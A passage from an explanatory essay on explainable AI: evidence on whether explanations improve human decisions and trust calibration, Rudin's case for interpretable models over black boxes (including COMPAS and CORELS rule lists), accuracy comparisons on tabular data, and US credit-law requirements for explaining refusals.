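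Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, which is high if, for example, the researchers didn't properly assign participants at random or reported only some of their results.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI | 0.09 |
| – studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 |
| – studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 |

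The first row is the combined effect of the AI's predictions and explanations. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.52 means that a random person with explained AI would outscore a random person without AI about 64 percent of the time. The second row is the effect of adding explanations to the predictions. Here, 0.09 corresponds to about 53 percent, and 50 percent would mean no difference. The weaker studies reported larger benefits, and in the studies with low risk of bias the benefit was not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, and its confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.15, includes zero.

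Feature attributions alone had an effect of 0.11, and counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the output, had an effect of −0.02. The difference between types of explanation was not significant.

Even a real gain in accuracy would not prove that people had learned when to trust the model. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a person working alone is right 60 percent of the time. If an explanation persuades the person to accept every answer, their accuracy rises to 80 percent, but they also accept all of the AI's mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues point to experiments that avoid this problem by using tasks at which people and AI are about equally good. In those experiments, explanations appeared to make people accept both correct and incorrect predictions more often.

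A stricter standard is whether a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. When participants got explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (effect −0.31, 95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they also learned the correct answers, the effect was 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

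Feedback may help people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them assigned it at random, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also hard to get in some settings where people most want explanations. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

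### Confidence and accuracy can come apart

Explanations can make people more confident in a decision without improving it. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a Carnegie Mellon University experiment using a task modeled on matching scientific papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped them, but they made worse decisions.

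Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction. They gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel to work out. For each puzzle, the students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw either a heat map or an explanation written by a language model. They could change their answer at each stage.

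| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

All of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer, and the explanation raised only the students' confidence. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was about 34 percent both before and after the explanation, so it didn't help them catch the AI's mistakes. With only 27 participants, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

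The same researchers got a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. They assigned 80 students to four kinds of support and chose six questions that the AI answered correctly and four that it got wrong.

| Support | Overall accuracy | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Gave the correct answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
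| With the AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A student who always followed the AI would have scored 60 percent, and only the group with the language model's explanations did better. These students followed correct answers more often and corrected more of the wrong ones, which is what appropriate trust requires. They still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

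Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations work better for verbal questions than for visual puzzles, but caution that the experiments also differed in the AI models and the quality of the explanations. The LSAT result is good evidence that an explanation can improve decisions, but weaker evidence that it makes a model transparent. A written argument can help someone solve a logic question even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

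People can also rely on explanations instead of checking the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims or call for more research. Participants could open the documents each verdict was based on, and they found these the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who also got written explanations consulted the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate.

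### When explanations reduce overreliance

DARPA's program reached a more favorable conclusion. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by program manager Matt Turek, summarizes user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of whom took part unsupervised, for instance on Mechanical Turk. People preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were also more helpful when the AI was wrong.

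That last finding is compatible with the study of clinicians. DARPA found that explanations helped more when the model was wrong, not that they prevented most of the harm. In the clinicians' study, the heat maps were associated with 2.3 extra points of accuracy when the model was biased and 1.5 when it was not. Neither figure is reliable enough to confirm DARPA's finding, but they show that explanations could help more with a wrong model and still leave most of the harm in place. DARPA's teams also tested many kinds of explanation on many tasks, while the clinicians saw only heat maps. Turek's slides give no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped.

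The effort of checking may account for some of the remaining difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the cost of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. A simplified version of the argument is that if the AI is wrong with probability $p$, a correct answer is worth $B$, and checking reliably finds the correct answer at a cost of $c$ in effort, then accepting the AI's answer unchecked is worth $(1-p)B$ on average and checking it is worth $B - c$. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

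$$pB > c$$

An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers $c$ enough to change this balance. It makes little difference if the task is easy without help, or if understanding the explanation takes as much work as doing the task.

In five experiments, a total of 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. In easy mazes, people who got explanations followed wrong answers as often as people who got only the AI's answer. In harder mazes, people who got explanations followed wrong answers less often than people who didn't, and the reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also followed wrong answers less often when the researchers paid more for correct ones.

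This kind of help works well for mazes because following a proposed route is much quicker than finding one. Heat maps on X-rays save less work. The highlighted bones may have been easy to see, but a clinician has to read the X-ray to judge whether a highlighted patch of lung indicates pneumonia, and that is most of the work of diagnosing it without AI.

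## Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models instead?

Cynthia Rudin argues that when decisions can seriously harm people, such as those on bail, medical treatment and credit, an interpretable model should normally make the predictions that people act on. Her paper also covers finding faults in models. She accepts that a black box can be useful for finding out how accurately a task can be done. When she wrote the paper, she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box.

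Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes are unreliable and, separately, that black boxes are usually unnecessary because interpretable models can be just as accurate. If an interpretable model is as accurate, there is little reason to settle for even a good explanation of a black box. If it is less accurate, a hospital or court has to weigh the lost accuracy against the risk of being misled by an explanation.

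### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the black box, and people could use it instead of the black box because they can follow it. So if anyone still needs the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere.

She gives the example of an explanation model that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time. Because the explanations are wrong the other 10 percent of the time, she argues, nobody can trust them or the black box. If a bank turned down 1,000 applicants, 100 of them could get misleading explanations.

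But the bank could find those 100 cases by comparing both models' results on every application. The other 900 are harder to check because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin considers this the more important problem and would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends."

An explanation can also be incomplete without being wrong. "You would have qualified with $1,000 less debt" may be exactly true of a black box, even though it reveals little else about the model. Rudin objects that several different changes might have been enough, and that the lender doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant. These limits make the statement less useful, but not false. Her claim that explanations "must be wrong" therefore applies to surrogate models meant to stand in for the whole black box, not to every statement about it.

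Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that a tool like LIME calculates differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He denies that this prevents it from giving people real understanding, because scientists learn from false simplifications all the time. One is the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure $P$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of an amount $n$ of gas, with $R$ as a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract each other. No such molecules exist, but the law is roughly right in a wide range of conditions, and users can learn from its omission of attraction that attraction hardly matters there. Fleisher argues that LIME does something similar when it gives most features a weight of zero. The reader learns that those features hardly matter near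 this input and can concentrate on the rest.

This shows that a false model can be informative. But physicists know when the gas law breaks down, while people who use LIME often don't know when its explanations fail. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about which features matter most, and that successful uses may be relatively rare for now. He is arguing against the claim that post-hoc explanations can't work in principle, so his reply doesn't settle how often they work in practice.

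*SIDEs* (2024) describes a harmful simplification in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while those from farms traveled much farther. As a result, it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later removed. A feature attribution also divides responsibility among inputs, so a similar error would defeat its purpose.

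Another reply to Rudin is that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough." Oh and Jin (2026) use that phrase in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* for a standard that varies with context. A developer looking for leaked data can work with a rough explanation, because they can easily remove a suspicious feature and retrain the model. A rejected loan applicant can't run that check. Fleisher himself holds that a lender owes applicants the true reason for a refusal, and fails them if the decision was based on something other than the stated reason. So "faithful enough" is a demanding standard in the cases Rudin cares about most.

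### COMPAS and a three-rule alternative

In 2016, the news organization ProPublica investigated COMPAS, the secret score for predicting arrests, by fitting a linear surrogate model to the scores with race as a feature. Race still made a difference after the surrogate accounted for age and criminal history, and according to Rudin, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, in which case a linear surrogate can be misleading about race. An invented score shows how this can happen. Suppose that the score is the square of a person's number of past offenses and ignores race completely:

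| Person | Past offenses | Actual score | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Group A | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 8.7 |

The best-fitting linear surrogate starts at −0.9, adds 2.8 for each past offense and adds 1.2 for anyone in group B. It accounts for 97 percent of the variation in the scores, but it misrepresents the role of race because a straight line can't follow the curve, and the group term makes up some of the difference.

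ProPublica's surrogate therefore doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race. Rudin says only that COMPAS may well not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. Her objection doesn't affect another of ProPublica's findings, that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. ProPublica found this by comparing the scores with later arrests, which doesn't require a surrogate.

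Secrecy causes much of this dispute. Rudin infers from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. The COMPAS case therefore supports publishing models more than it supports giving up on explaining complicated ones.

As an alternative, Rudin presents a complete model with three rules and a default:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
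2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three past offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules look like something a person made up, but they come from CORELS, a machine-learning algorithm that Rudin helped develop. CORELS searches for the list of rules $f$ that minimizes

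$$\frac{\text{training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{all training cases}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules in } f$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to eliminate most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

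Rudin reports that the three rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error on data from Broward County, Florida. That doesn't mean either is very accurate, or that the rules are fair. They predict an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. The rule list's advantage is that a defendant's lawyer can see this and challenge it.

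Users can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

She also argues that long questionnaires invite mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff get each of 130 entries wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the share of forms with at least one error is

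$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

or about 73 percent. With only age, sex and past offenses to enter, it would be about 3 percent. The 1 percent error rate is Rudin's assumption, and a form with an error doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. One mistake among 130 entries may barely change the score, while a mistyped age could reverse the prediction of the rule list. But a defendant can check three entries and work out the prediction by hand, which nobody outside the company can do with COMPAS.

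### Does an interpretable model have to be less accurate?

Defenders of black boxes usually argue that they are more accurate. DARPA's 2016 slides illustrated this with a chart of prediction accuracy against explainability, which placed deep learning and decision trees at opposite ends. Rudin calls the chart fictional because it has no data behind it, has no units on its axes, and doesn't name the algorithms needed to reproduce it. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep-learning model from 2018.

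She is right that the chart is not evidence of a trade-off. But DARPA's slides label it "notional," and DARPA used it to set a goal of making models more explainable while keeping them accurate. In a retrospective on the program, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reported some evidence that explainability can even improve performance. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra guidance about what to learn. That supports building explanation into the training, but it is little evidence about explanations produced afterward.

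Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. When data is limited, many different models often perform almost equally well, and she calls these the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that people can understand. She presents this as likely but not guaranteed, and such a model may still be hard to find.

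Her practical evidence comes partly from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The researchers improved performance much more by reading the models, finding errors in the data and trying again. Their most accurate models were sparse and used meaningful features.

Recent comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns) mostly support her. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares explainable boosting machines, the additive models described earlier, with two widely used black boxes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared an explainable boosting machine with nine other models in their heart-attack study. Both studies use AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC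 of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Explainable boosting machine | Best black box |
|---|---|---|
| 24 real-world datasets | 0.9080 | 0.9094 |
| Heart-attack survey | 0.8430 | 0.8440 |

In the first row, the black box would rank about one or two more pairs per thousand correctly. In the heart-attack survey, the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. Two features, an earlier heart diagnosis and a chest scan, were largely consequences of heart disease. Removing them lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, after which all ten models' AUCs were within 0.0045 of one another.

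The heart-attack study also tested whether a readable model is easier to repair. At the chosen threshold, the boosting machine detected 75 percent of past heart attacks among women and 89 percent among men. The researchers edited the parts of the model that involved sex and adjusted its baseline for each group, which reduced the gap to about one percentage point. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and also worked on a black box, but the readable model had the advantage that anyone could inspect the change.

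*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated modern additive models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a black box to decide which features a boosting machine should consider together. The resulting model ranked above XGBoost, a popular black box, across a collection of regression datasets.

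But matching XGBoost no longer shows that an interpretable model is as accurate as the best black box. Tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on many datasets, hold the top four places among 99 methods on a benchmark of 51 datasets in *TabAbax* (2026). The leader wins about 95 percent of its comparisons with other methods, though a win can be by a tiny margin. In the heart-attack study, however, two older foundation models gave no meaningful advantage.

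Interpretable models can also take more work to build, as Rudin acknowledges. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. For classification, no method was consistently best, so a team may have to try several. Rudin thinks spending the extra time is better than using a flawed model when the stakes are high.

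### Images and language

The case for interpretable models is weaker when the input is a photograph or a document. Three rules about individual pixels would not make sense the way three rules about age and past offenses do. Rudin concedes that deep learning has a major advantage in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

Rudin proposes a prototype network as a solution. During training, the network picks out typical parts of the images, such as the head of a blue jay. To classify a new picture, it measures how closely parts of the picture resemble these prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. The prototypes and similarity scores are part of the calculation, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

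Knowing which prototype the network used doesn't explain why it scored the two parts as similar. *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's judgment. Deliberate changes to an image, or ordinary JPEG compression, could make the network match parts that don't look alike. The similarity score accurately reflects the network's calculation, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the two parts look alike to a person.

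Language models are even harder to replace, because no decision tree can do what they do. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box, and that language models have ended that choice in many fields.

Leonelli proposes dividing the work instead. For a benefits claim, a language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, would then use these facts to reach a conclusion. An applicant could challenge a particular step of that reasoning. But if the language model misreads a payslip, the network's reasoning will be visible but start from a false fact. Leonelli acknowledges that translating between the language model and the network is an unsolved problem.

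### Can people follow interpretable models?

A model with a readable structure may still be too big to read. The explainable boosting machines that came so close to the best black box on 24 datasets averaged 2,278 fitted units, and Rudin cites research suggesting that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. In the same comparison, models with 14 to 28 times fewer units trailed the strongest models by an average of 0.006 to 0.014 AUC across 40 datasets. So a model that experts can inspect piece by piece may lose little accuracy, while one that a defendant or patient could understand as a whole may lose somewhat more.

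Even small models can confuse people. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested how well people understood models in two public-policy settings, for example by asking them to anticipate a model's output or identify its most important feature. Black boxes were about as understandable as interpretable models, and more information about a model sometimes made people do worse. These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that people will understand a model because its form is simple. Interpretable models still have the advantage that an expert who takes the time can check exactly what they compute.

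Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to defend on the current evidence. It would show where a black box is barely more accurate than an interpretable model, while still allowing black boxes where they are much more accurate.

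### Explanations in US credit law

US law already requires lenders to explain refusals. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) confirmed that lenders must give applicants specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders that rely on them must still be able to validate their accuracy, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the circular interpreted, still requires lenders to give reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's explicit instruction to validate the explanations behind them.
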